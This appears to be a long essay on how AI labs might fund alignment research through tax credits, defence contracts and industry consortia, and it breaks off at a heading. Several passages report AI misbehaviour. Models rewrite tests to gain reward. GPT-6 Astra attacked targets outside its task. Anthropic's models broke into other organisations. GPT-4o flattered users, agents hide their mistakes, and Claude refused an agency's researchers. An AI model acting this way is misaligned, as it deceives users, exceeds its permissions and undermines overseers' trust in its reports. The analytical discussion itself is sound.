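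A credit of just over 40 per cent would make the basic project profitable. If the credit also covered applied research at the same rate, however, companies would start applied projects that cost $10 million but were worth little more than $6 million to anyone.

Akcigit and colleagues fitted an economic model to French data and found that uniform credits can worsen the balance between basic and applied research, because they oversubsidise applied research. In the model, society gained significantly more from policies aimed at public basic research and its transmission to companies. This result depends on their estimate of how much more other industries benefit from basic research than from applied research, which is harder to measure than what a company spends.

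The American credit does not depend on a project's value to society. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard University, objects that research on targeting advertisements better qualifies. The credit also excludes some work that might be valuable, such as social science research.

### What an alignment team could claim

Most of an alignment team's costs appear to qualify for the American credit. The credit covers the wages of people who do research, directly supervise it or directly support it. It also covers payments to use someone else's computers, and 65 per cent of most payments to outside researchers. A team that spends $20 million a year on salaries and $10 million on rented computing could bring its lab about $2.5 million a year at the average rate. The credit does not cover the cost of buying chips or data centres, so a lab can claim more of its computing costs if it rents.

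Some alignment work may fail the other tests. The research must aim at a new or improved product, process or piece of software, and better reliability counts as an improvement. Training a model to stay within its permissions should qualify, but a study of how AI systems might behave in twenty years is harder to connect to a product. The law also excludes research on a product after commercial production begins, and much research on software for a company's internal use. These rules could exclude studies of models already on sale or tools for monitoring a lab's own agents, depending on how the tax authority applies them to AI. Google DeepMind's research in London doesn't qualify, because the credit covers only work done in the United States.

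The credit gives a lab no reason to move money from capability research to alignment, because it cuts the cost of both by the same proportion. If the lab spends $3 billion on making models more capable and $30 million on alignment, an 8 per cent credit is worth $240 million for the first and $2.4 million for the second. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to extend a chipmaking tax credit to cover AI servers, data centres and power equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*. This would make computing cheaper for alignment teams too, but most of the benefit would go to whoever uses the most computing.

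A company doesn't need excess profits to use the credit, because it also pays tax on ordinary profits. If its excess profits disappeared and it still made $1 billion in ordinary profit, it would owe $210 million in tax and could use credits to cancel up to about $157 million of that.

A lab that makes losses gets no such help at first. Google and Meta can use credits against the tax on their other businesses, but a lab without a profitable parent may have to wait until it has taxable profits of its own. If it runs short of cash before then and has to choose which teams to keep, the credits won't help it pay salaries.

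### Proposals for a safety credit

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, began asking Republicans in Congress for a 25 per cent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than it had the year before and publish its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress left the credit out of the tax law it passed that July.

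In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) also argue for using the tax system to encourage safety research, because companies spend much less on it than on making AI more capable. A version described on TaxProf Blog would cover verifiable spending on alignment research, interpretability, testing against attacks and staff training. It is modeled on the American tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases.

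Orphan drugs are much easier to define than alignment research. The main American test for a rare disease is that fewer than 200,000 people in the country have it. But training a model on people's judgements of its answers can make it both safer and more useful, so a lab could claim much of its product work as alignment. If a safety credit paid 25 per cent and the ordinary credit 8 per cent, a lab that relabelled $100 million of capability research would gain $17 million.

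The proposed credit also covers much more than alignment. The eight qualifying areas listed by Americans for Responsible Innovation include data privacy and protection against unauthorised access, which business customers already demand. A lab could collect the credit for work in those areas without hiring any alignment researchers. The requirement to publish would at least let other labs use the results, though some security findings would also help attackers.

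A tax credit only for spending above the previous year's level would do little for an established team. A lab that spent $30 million a year on alignment would get no credit, while one that alternated between $20 million and $40 million would qualify every second year. If a lab lost its profits and cut the team's budget from $30 million to $25 million, it would get no credit for the $25 million it was still spending.

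## Government and defence contracts

A tax credit lets a company choose its own research and find its own customers. A government can also be the customer, and then it has a say in what the company studies.

Suppose a navy wants better submarine batteries. The government could give a university a grant to study battery chemistry, which requires the scientists only to do their best. It could sign a research contract with a company to develop and test a new battery, with deadlines and a result to deliver. Or it could order 500 finished batteries under a purchase contract. In the United States, agencies may use a research contract only if they mainly want to acquire something for the government's own use. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) reports that agencies awarded $37.5 billion of these contracts in 2015, compared with $3.6 billion in grants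 to businesses.

### Research that wins later orders

American agencies must usually let companies compete for purchase contracts, but the law makes exceptions, such as when changing the supplier of a specialised system would waste money or cause long delays. An agency can then order the product from the company that developed it. Belenzon and Cioaca call this guaranteed demand, and it gives companies a reason to spend their own money on research.

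Suppose a company could spend $10 million on research that would raise its chance of winning the navy's research contract from 30 to 50 per cent. If the winner also gets the order for the batteries, at a profit of $100 million, the extra chance is worth $20 million, so the company should do the research. If the navy instead lets anyone bid to make the batteries, the research might raise the company's chance of getting the order by only 5 percentage points, and lower bids might cut the profit to $40 million. The research would then be worth $2 million, so the company would not do it.

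In 2021, NASA chose only SpaceX to continue developing a Moon lander. Blue Origin, a losing bidder, offered to pay up to $2 billion of the cost if NASA let it back into the program. NASA did not respond, but it held a second competition, and in 2023 Blue Origin won a $3.4 billion contract and said it would spend more than that of its own money. Belenzon and Cioaca interpret the first offer as an attempt to win later orders. Patronage could also explain the offer, because Blue Origin's owner, Jeff Bezos, is one of the richest people in the world and has long wanted people to live in space.

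A company can respond to guaranteed demand without excess profits if it has enough cash to last until the order comes. The order may bring excess profit, since the company has no competitor for it. So this motive depends on the government continuing to buy without competition.

### How much research the contracts produce

Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, matched $4.2 trillion of American government contracts to listed companies. They found that research contracts led companies to invest more in science, an effect known as crowding in. The effect was concentrated in large companies that both do research and make products.

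A company with promising technology may win more contracts and also do more research, so simply comparing the two could mislead. The economists therefore predicted each company's contracts from things it did not control. One was the value of research contracts awarded to the rest of its industry. Another was the gap between the president's budget request for an agency and the amount Congress approved, which depends partly on political bargaining.

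In the working paper, which used a larger set of contracts from 1980 to 2015, another $10 million in research contracts led the average company to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on research and publish 3 per cent more scientific papers. That increase amounts to less than half a paper and was only borderline significant. There was no clear effect on patents.

The spending estimate depends heavily on the method. Without the correction meant to isolate the contracts' causal effect, it falls from $4.7 million to about $0.6 million. Belenzon and Cioaca think this is because the government tends to give research contracts to struggling industries, which hides the effect in a simple comparison. They also studied industries that received many more research contracts just after the Cold War while their total sales changed little. In those industries, too, the increase was in science rather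 than patents.

Contracts from the US Air Force, Navy and Army raised the number of papers companies published, but contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, did not. The three services awarded at least half of their contract money as production orders without competition, while DARPA awarded 0.2 per cent of its money that way. This supports the explanation that companies do more research when it can lead to guaranteed demand, rather than simply because government money pays for laboratories they can also use for other work. However, DARPA also buys a different kind of research from the services, which could also explain the result.

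The contracts mostly increased science that a company would struggle to profit from in the market. The effect was strong for papers that rivals' patents cited heavily, and for papers that the company's own patents did not cite. Much alignment research is also hard to profit from because rivals can use it, so a large government buyer could, in principle, give labs a reason to do it.

The effect has weakened as the government has separated research from production. Laws passed in 1984 and 1994 encouraged competition and the purchase of ordinary commercial products. The share of contract money that went to production orders awarded without competition fell from 57 per cent in 1980 to 34 per cent in 2020. Companies that published no science and employed no well-known scientists received 6 per cent of the sample's contract money in 1980 and 43 per cent in 2015. Belenzon and Cioaca suggest that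 this may have contributed to the decline of corporate science.

### What investors think a contract is worth

*The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) measured how share prices responded to news of research contracts between 1984 and 2015. On average, a contract raised a company's market value by 19 times the most it could earn from the contract itself, so a contract worth up to $5 million would add $95 million. Investors seem to have been paying mainly for the later orders they expected.

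The gains varied widely around the average. Only 7.5 per cent of the companies received even one contract from the most valuable quarter. The gains were linked to later production orders only when the government awarded those orders without competition to large companies or companies that did their own production. Share prices may also have risen partly because investors learned from a contract about a company's technology, which could help it sell to other customers.

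### Hughes after the Cold War

Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960 at the Malibu, California, research laboratory of Hughes Aircraft, an American defence company. He had just finished a related device for the US Army, and he persuaded Hughes to pay for the laser, on a budget of about $50,000. Hughes could not have secured orders for a device that did not yet exist, but it had good reason to expect that the military would buy something useful. It later sold the army laser rangefinders for tanks.

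Between 1988 and 1992, as the Cold War ended, the Pentagon's spending on contracts fell by 38 per cent. Hughes cut thousands of jobs, and its owner, General Motors, sold the defence business to Raytheon in 1997. Hughes's research laboratory became a separate company, HRL Laboratories, which General Motors and Raytheon owned together. Boeing became a part-owner after buying Hughes's satellite business in 2000. The laboratory survived because several companies and the government agencies that still gave it contracts had a use for its work.

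Two objections to relying on military money are that it can be cut suddenly and that the military decides what scientists study. The historian Paul Forman argued in 1987 that military funding had turned American physics towards techniques and devices the armed forces wanted, even though physicists felt free to choose their problems. Belenzon and Cioaca found no sign that research contracts reduced companies' work in unrelated fields. This partly answers the second objection, but the additional research could still have followed the military's interests.

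Secrecy is another problem. The rise in published papers shows that contracts did not make all the research secret, but nobody can count the results that companies were not allowed to publish. A lab doing secret alignment research would get less help from outsiders and might have to pay its scientists more.

### The Pentagon's agreements with AI labs

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements, mainly for prototypes, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI was to develop AI tools for combat and administrative work, and Anthropic was to build prototypes using the Pentagon's data and help officials anticipate hostile uses of AI. The Pentagon did not promise to spend the full amounts, and it committed only about $2 million when it announced OpenAI's agreement.

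These agreements could lead to guaranteed demand. If the Pentagon chose a company competitively and the company completes a prototype under one of these agreements, American law lets the Pentagon give it a production contract without a new competition. The labs also make the products they research, as did the companies that gained most from research contracts.

However, the labs already sell similar models to everyone, so they would do most of the research without the Pentagon. Even the full $200 million was less than two days of Anthropic's sales in the spring of 2026. The Pentagon also wants several suppliers. In June 2026 it said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026).

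### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

By then the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and talks failed early in 2026. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Governments usually reserve that label for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries.

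The Pentagon issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked the first. She found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied the company a fair process, according to news reports quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026).

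The Pentagon won the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, but the second covers "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority therefore held that the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic meant harm. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

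On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary of defence "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case.

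The second designation remained in force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the military was not using Claude for "war activities". He also claimed that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader than the two limits at the centre of the talks. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) includes his remarks.

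### Testing by government institutes

Governments also test AI models without buying them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested both companies' models. The announcements describe access and joint research, but no payments to the labs.

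These tests still help a lab find flaws in its products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites for customers. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day. Outside testers may replace some of a lab's own testing, but the lab still has to fix what they find. If the fault is in how the model behaves, as when the British institute found GPT-6 Astra attacking targets outside its task, fixing it may require alignment research.

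How much a lab will spend on alignment research depends on the consequences of not doing it. Testing of AI models in the United States is still largely voluntary, including a programme that the National Security Agency runs under a presidential order of June 2026. OpenAI says it supports federal testing of advanced models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A lab would have a stronger reason to pay for alignment research if its models had to pass tests before it could sell them to the government.

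### Whether governments pay for alignment research

Some public agencies have paid for research close to alignment. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's Explainable AI programme paid universities and companies, including PARC, to make AI systems' decisions easier to understand. Britain's AI Security Institute funds alignment research outside the institute. But if DARPA's other contracts are a guide, an agency that pays for research without buying products gives a lab little reason to add its own money. The public descriptions of the 2025 Pentagon agreements don't list alignment research as something the labs had to deliver.

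A government could still pay for alignment research indirectly. Contractors can often charge part of their own research to the government as overhead, much as AT&T recovered the cost of Bell Labs from telephone subscribers. This works when the price depends on the contractor's costs, but a lab that sells access to a model at a commercial price can't add the cost of its alignment team to the bill.

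Demand for alignment work is more likely to come from a buyer that needs reliable models. Suppose a lab has a $100 million yearly contract and keeps half after costs. If a $30 million alignment team raises the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points, the team is worth $10 million to the lab for that contract, a third of what it costs. With a $1 billion contract, the team would be worth $100 million.

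However, the Pentagon's idea of reliability may differ from a lab's. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the court cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account that criticises the ruling.

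In this case, the developer and the user wanted different things from the model. A military buyer has reason to pay for research that makes a model follow orders accurately, resist hijacking and report its mistakes, but it may see teaching the model to refuse some orders as introducing a defect. The two kinds of research overlap, because a lab must be able to predict when its model will refuse before it can make the model refuse more or less often.

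### What Anthropic's limits cost it

Anthropic's limits on how its AI can be used cost it some business, but little of it was direct sales to the government. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts brought in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue. At Anthropic's sales rate in spring 2026, 1 per cent would be about $460 million a year. The share might have been higher without the ban.

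Anthropic puts its losses at billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed the figure, and Anthropic, which is suing, has a reason to emphasise the harm. If the figure is right, most of the loss must have come from other customers, or from government contracts Anthropic expected to win later. Defence contractors may have to stop using Claude for work on Pentagon contracts, and some might find it simpler to drop Claude altogether. Despite the dispute, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November.

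Anthropic lost this business because of its limits on how customers may use its model, not because it employed an alignment team. It could have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept every alignment researcher who was willing to stay. The dispute also doesn't show that every lab with such limits will lose its contracts. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which is close to what Anthropic wanted. The outcome may have depended on the exact wording or on who had the final say over a particular use. If Judge Lin was right about retaliation, Anthropic's public criticism mattered too.

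## Sharing research through industry consortia

AI labs that compete for the same government contracts could still share the cost of research they all need. Companies in other industries have done this through research consortia, organisations that members fund jointly and whose results they can all use. Members avoid duplicating work and can afford research that helps the whole group, even if no single member would gain enough to pay for it alone.

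### Why rivals join and why they stay out

Suppose a project costs $12 million and would be worth $8 million to each of three rival companies, even after allowing for competition between them. The results leak, so all three can use them regardless of who pays.

| Companies that pay | Cost to each payer | Gain to each payer | Gain to each company that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $12 million | −$4 million | $8 million |
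| Two | $6 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| All three | $4 million | $4 million | – |

No company would fund the project alone, although it is worth $24 million to the three together. If they split the cost equally, each gains $4 million. If one company leaves the other two to pay, it gains $8 million, and the other two still go ahead because each gains $2 million. If two companies stay out, the third drops the project and nobody gains anything.

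Companies can benefit from research they did not help fund, which economists call free-riding. In the 1990s, according to the National Research Council, cable television companies built networks with optical technology from Bell Labs and government-funded research. A consortium can discourage free-riding by withholding its results from outsiders for a while. If a year's delay cuts a project's value to an outsider from $8 million to $3 million, each company does better by joining, as long as membership costs less than the $5 million difference.

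Members also have a reason to keep their best people in-house. Suppose an engineer is worth $1 million a year to their employer and would be worth $1.5 million to a consortium of three. The employer would get only a third of that benefit, or $500,000, so it will send someone less useful.

Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, was another obstacle in the United States. A company harmed by an antitrust violation can normally collect three times its losses. Congress lowered this risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The act requires courts to weigh a joint research project's effects on competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. If the members notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who wins an antitrust suit over the project can collect only actual losses, plus interest and legal costs.

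### SEMATECH

In the 1980s American chipmakers were losing business to Japanese competitors, and the Defense Department worried about relying on foreign chips. In 1987 fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that the government paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year.

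Each member of SEMATECH paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million in sales therefore paid 2 per cent, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5 per cent. Members also lent the consortium about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for six months to two and a half years. Executives at smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for so long.

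SEMATECH concentrated on manufacturing rather than basic research. It tested factory equipment, looked for ways to reduce defects and worked on etching narrower lines onto chips. To discourage free-riding, it at first made equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members any machine developed with its help. Non-members and equipment makers objected, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. By then it was spending more than half its budget on projects with equipment makers. Three members left in the next two years, complaining that it had strayed from its original purpose of developing better manufacturing processes.

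Irwin and Klenow tested whether SEMATECH led its members to do more research or the same research more cheaply. They compared members with non-members among 71 companies from 1970 to 1993. After they allowed for permanent differences between companies, membership was associated with a fall of about 1.4 percentage points in research and development spending as a share of sales. This came to about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's total.

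Their explanation was that members no longer had to duplicate each other's work. They described the research a member benefits from with a formula like this:

E = I + (1 + g) × u × C

- E is the member's effective research.
- I is what it spends on its own research.
- C is what all the members together pay the consortium.
- g is the public money added for each dollar from members.
- u is how useful a dollar of the consortium's research is to the member, compared with a dollar of its own.

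If fourteen members of equal size each pay 1 per cent of sales, C is 14 per cent of one member's sales. Matching public money doubles this to 28 per cent. If u is about 0.086, the consortium's research replaces work that would have cost each member 2.4 per cent of its sales. After paying its dues, the member saves 1.4 per cent, as in Irwin and Klenow's estimate. So SEMATECH could have saved its members a lot of money even if each dollar of its research replaced less than nine cents of their own. Without the subsidy, however, the research would have replaced work costing only 1.2 per cent of sales, and the net saving of 0.2 per cent would hardly have justified joining.

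Irwin and Klenow thought this kind of saving didn't justify a government subsidy for SEMATECH, since companies already had a reason to cooperate. Flamm and Wang disagreed in *SEMATECH Revisited*, pointing out that sharing research can also make new projects profitable, so a fall in total spending doesn't show that SEMATECH paid only for work its members would have done anyway.

For example, suppose two chipmakers each need the same $20 million of preliminary research before starting a $10 million project. If each project would earn $25 million, neither company will start alone. If they split the cost of the preliminary research, each spends $20 million in total and makes a $5 million profit, so their combined spending rises from nothing to $40 million. But if each project would earn $35 million, both companies would have gone ahead alone, and sharing cuts their combined spending from $60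 million to $40 million. An industry may have projects of both kinds, so the change in total spending reflects only the net effect.

Flamm and Wang also found mistakes in the published results and noted that 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips. When they added more companies and extended the data to 1998, their estimates still suggested that SEMATECH had somewhat reduced its members' spending, but were too imprecise to show by how much.

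The members' decisions are better evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them. After public funding ended in 1996, they paid more than they had before. SEMATECH also began working with foreign chipmakers, although it had turned away a Japanese applicant in 1988.

### Bellcore

The seven regional telephone companies created by the AT&T break-up jointly owned Bellcore, which began with about 4,000 people from Bell Labs. According to Dinger's *Telcordia Technologies, Inc*, the court required a shared laboratory for reasons of national security and emergency preparedness. All seven owners had to support it but could choose which optional projects to fund.

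Bellcore made advances in superconductors and wrote much of the software that the telephone companies used to run their networks. The terms of the break-up barred it from designing or making equipment for sale, though it could build prototypes.

Bellcore's owners served different parts of the country, so at first they had little reason to hide research from each other, but within a few years they began to see each other as competitors. One of them, US West, gave notice that it would leave when its funding commitment ended in 1990. It stayed after Bellcore agreed to do private work for individual owners and keep the results from the others for two years. But two owners could now pay for the same research without knowing it, which removed much of the advantage of sharing a laboratory.

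The owners also built their own laboratories and hired staff away from Bellcore. Hoke reported in *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale* that many of Bellcore's more talented senior researchers had been leaving for several years. The owners put Bellcore up for sale in April 1995, when it had 6,000 employees and about $1 billion in annual sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baby Bells to Put Research Lab Up for Sale* (1995). Science Applications International Corporation, a defence contractor, agreed to buy it the following year for about $700 million. Bellcore then had to find other customers and radically changed its research.

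### The Semiconductor Research Corporation

Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, and other industry leaders set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) in 1982, two years before Congress eased the antitrust rules. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Semiconductor Research Corporation* page calls it the first high-tech research consortium. Unlike SEMATECH and Bellcore, the SRC pays for research at universities, including basic research.

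By 1991 SRC had committed more than $150 million and was supporting over half of the general silicon research at American universities, according to a National Science Foundation grant record. SRC is still running, with more than 20 member companies and more than 1,200 sponsored students, according to GrantForward, a website that lists research funding.

SRC probably lasted partly because it was cheap. Its first $150 million came to about $17 million a year, shared among many companies. The chip industry spent $14 billion on research and development in 2000, mostly on developing products, according to the National Academies. Members also gave up few secrets, because the research took place at universities and was far from becoming a product.

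Training students also benefited the members. Testimony to the House Science Committee describes developing technical talent for member companies as one of SRC's purposes. Nonmembers could read the published papers and try to hire the same students, but members could get to know the students earlier and help choose what they studied.

### Whether members still need their own researchers

SEMATECH replaced only a small part of its members' research. Members paid SEMATECH about 1 per cent of their sales and spent roughly 10 per cent on research and development overall. They still needed their own engineers to use SEMATECH's results, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts. Several executives told government auditors that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through direct contact between people. A member without its own engineers would have had nobody to send there to learn it.

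A consortium could cut what AI labs spend on alignment without reducing what they learn. Suppose four labs each spend $10 million developing the same test for deception. If they develop it together, each pays $2.5 million, plus perhaps $1 million for staff to adapt it to its own models. Their combined spending falls from $40 million to $14 million.

However, duplication is useful when tests are unreliable. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better in OpenAI's own test than an early version did in the British government's simulations. If every lab had relied on OpenAI's test, they could all have missed the problem the simulations found. Labs can share the cost of building tests, but they should be wary of relying on a single shared test.

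### Joint funds for AI safety

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on AI safety. Later that year, they and several philanthropic funders set up the AI Safety Fund, which pays independent researchers. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's total at over $10 million and says the latest recipients, announced in December 2025, were chosen from more than 100 proposals. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects.

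Much of this work concerns misuse rather than alignment. The call for proposals that closed in January 2025 covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The fund also partly paid for a test of whether models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Research on agents could include alignment, but a lab can support the fund without sharing anything about how it trains its models.

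The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is closer to a joint programme of alignment research. It started in 2025 with backers including Anthropic and several governments, and awarded its first grants in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that £27 million was available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The money went to about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of roughly £450,000 each. Like SRC, the project pays outside researchers and may train people the labs later hire.

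These sums are tiny compared with the labs' other spending. At Anthropic's rate of spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, the whole AI Safety Fund would last about five hours and the Alignment Project less than a day. There seems to be no published figure for what any lab spends on alignment research alone, but OpenAI's £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) would pay for only a quarter of the thirty-person team in the earlier examples.

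The labs also cooperate without pooling much money. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published the results. In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a joint framework on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and invited comments on it. The framework is useful to every lab, but it again mainly concerns misuse.

### What rival labs would share

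A lab has reason to share a project if sharing saves it more money than it loses in competitive advantage. Suppose it costs $12 million to develop a training method that keeps agents within their permissions. If three labs split the cost equally, each saves $8 million. If one lab would earn $50 million in profit from new customers by being the only one with the method, it should work alone. But if customers can't tell whose agents are more reliable, the lab would gain little by working alone, so it should share the cost.

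Because the evidence that customers pay for safety is weak, it is harder for a lab to justify an alignment team by its effect on sales, but the lab also gives up less by working with its rivals.

Labs would probably share tests for deception, ways to catch models sabotaging research, and common definitions of a serious incident. An accident at one lab could bring stricter rules for all of them, so each benefits when the others can detect these problems. They would be less willing to share methods that make agents noticeably more reliable, or anything that reveals how they train their best models. Interpretability research can be only partly shared, because labs can publish their methods but outsiders can't try them on an unreleased model without the lab's permission.

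The 1984 law also leaves some forms of cooperation unprotected. Labs could register a joint project to develop an alignment test, but the law does not cover agreements about how members market their own products. If the labs also agreed to release only models that passed the test, a court might find that agreement lawful, but if it did not, the labs could owe triple damages.

A lab that lost its excess profits would have more reason to split the cost of research, but also more reason to let richer rivals pay. It could stop contributing to the Alignment Project and still read whatever the researchers published, though it would need its own staff to apply the findings.

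## What alignment research does for a lab's products and legal duties

A lab without spare money could leave some alignment research to its rivals, but they would not fix its models or test them before release. How much of its alignment team it would keep therefore depends on what the team does. Alignment work falls into three kinds:

- Product work improves the current model, for example by training it not to invent sources.
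- Release evidence helps a lab or a regulator decide whether a model is fit to release. One example is a test of whether an agent exceeds its permissions.
- Long-term research is about systems that don't exist yet, such as how people could supervise an AI that is better than they are at its work.

Product work and gathering evidence for a model's release resemble applied research, because the lab needs an answer about a particular model. Long-term research, which is not about a particular model, is closer to basic research.

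A project can move from one kind to another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard way to train chatbots, began with simulated robots and Atari games. Work can also move in the other direction, when a fault in a product leads researchers to study how training shapes a model's reasoning in general.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39 per cent of the papers, interpretability for 24 per cent and safety tests for 11 per cent. They expected companies to favour feedback methods that were ready to use, because these bring benefits sooner and more reliably. Their count excludes the labs' unpublished work.

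### Training a model on people's preferences

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page. This is not the same as doing what a user asks. Asked to explain gravity to a child, such a model might continue with a list of similar requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI's alignment team used RLHF to correct this, with the help of 40 contractors:

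1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. Training then made high-scoring answers more likely, which is the reinforcement learning in the method's name.

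The reward model turns scores into predictions with a simple formula. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent.

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on the tests the team used.

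People's preferences don't measure everything a model can do. RLHF also made the models worse at some reading and translation tests, a decline known as an alignment tax. The team greatly reduced this decline by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the last step.

A company would want this method even if it had no money to spare. If the cost of running a model is proportional to its size, a lab that spends $10 million a year serving customers with the large model could serve them with the small one for about $75,000. Or it could keep the large model and sell much better answers. OpenAI soon used the same approach for ChatGPT. It had published the method, so rivals could use it too, but OpenAI still needed it for its own product.

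### Reward hacking in newer models

Labs have since found ways to rely less on human judges. One model can grade another's answers against written principles, and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Models now learn programming and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning with automatic checks of this kind.

Automatic checks allow reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing what its developer wanted. For example, it might rewrite the tests so that a broken program passes. A programmer who pays for the model will soon notice such failures, so the lab has a commercial reason to tighten the checks or train the model on tasks where the trick fails.

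Anthropic examined its training after its models broke into other organisations in 2026. It found that biased reasoning had become less common in its production models over time and suggested, with only some evidence, that newer training tasks were the reason. Its checks before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added new tests, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without breaking the rules. It also warned that reducing reward hacking was getting harder.

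### Faults that users don't notice

These examples may show only that alignment work is profitable when it fixes faults that users notice. RLHF also depends on people noticing faults. If contractors can't tell that a confident answer is wrong, they may rank it above an honest "I don't know", which trains the model to guess confidently. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users too much. OpenAI had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably helped cause the fault.

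Suppose an agent does 10 million jobs a year and hides a mistake in one of every 1,000. If each of these 10,000 hidden mistakes costs a customer $2,000, customers lose $20 million in total. If customers discover 5 per cent of the mistakes and the lab loses $2,000 in sales for each one discovered, the lab loses only $1 million. It would not pay $5 million to fix the fault, even though the fix would save its customers $20 million.

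The objection is therefore largely right about product work. It is weaker when a hidden fault can suddenly become public, because the lab may then lose far more than it would from occasional complaints. A fault also becomes easier to fix once someone has built a test that reveals it. Customers can't complain about faults they haven't noticed, so they give the lab little reason to build that test, but a regulator could give it a reason.

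### What the law requires

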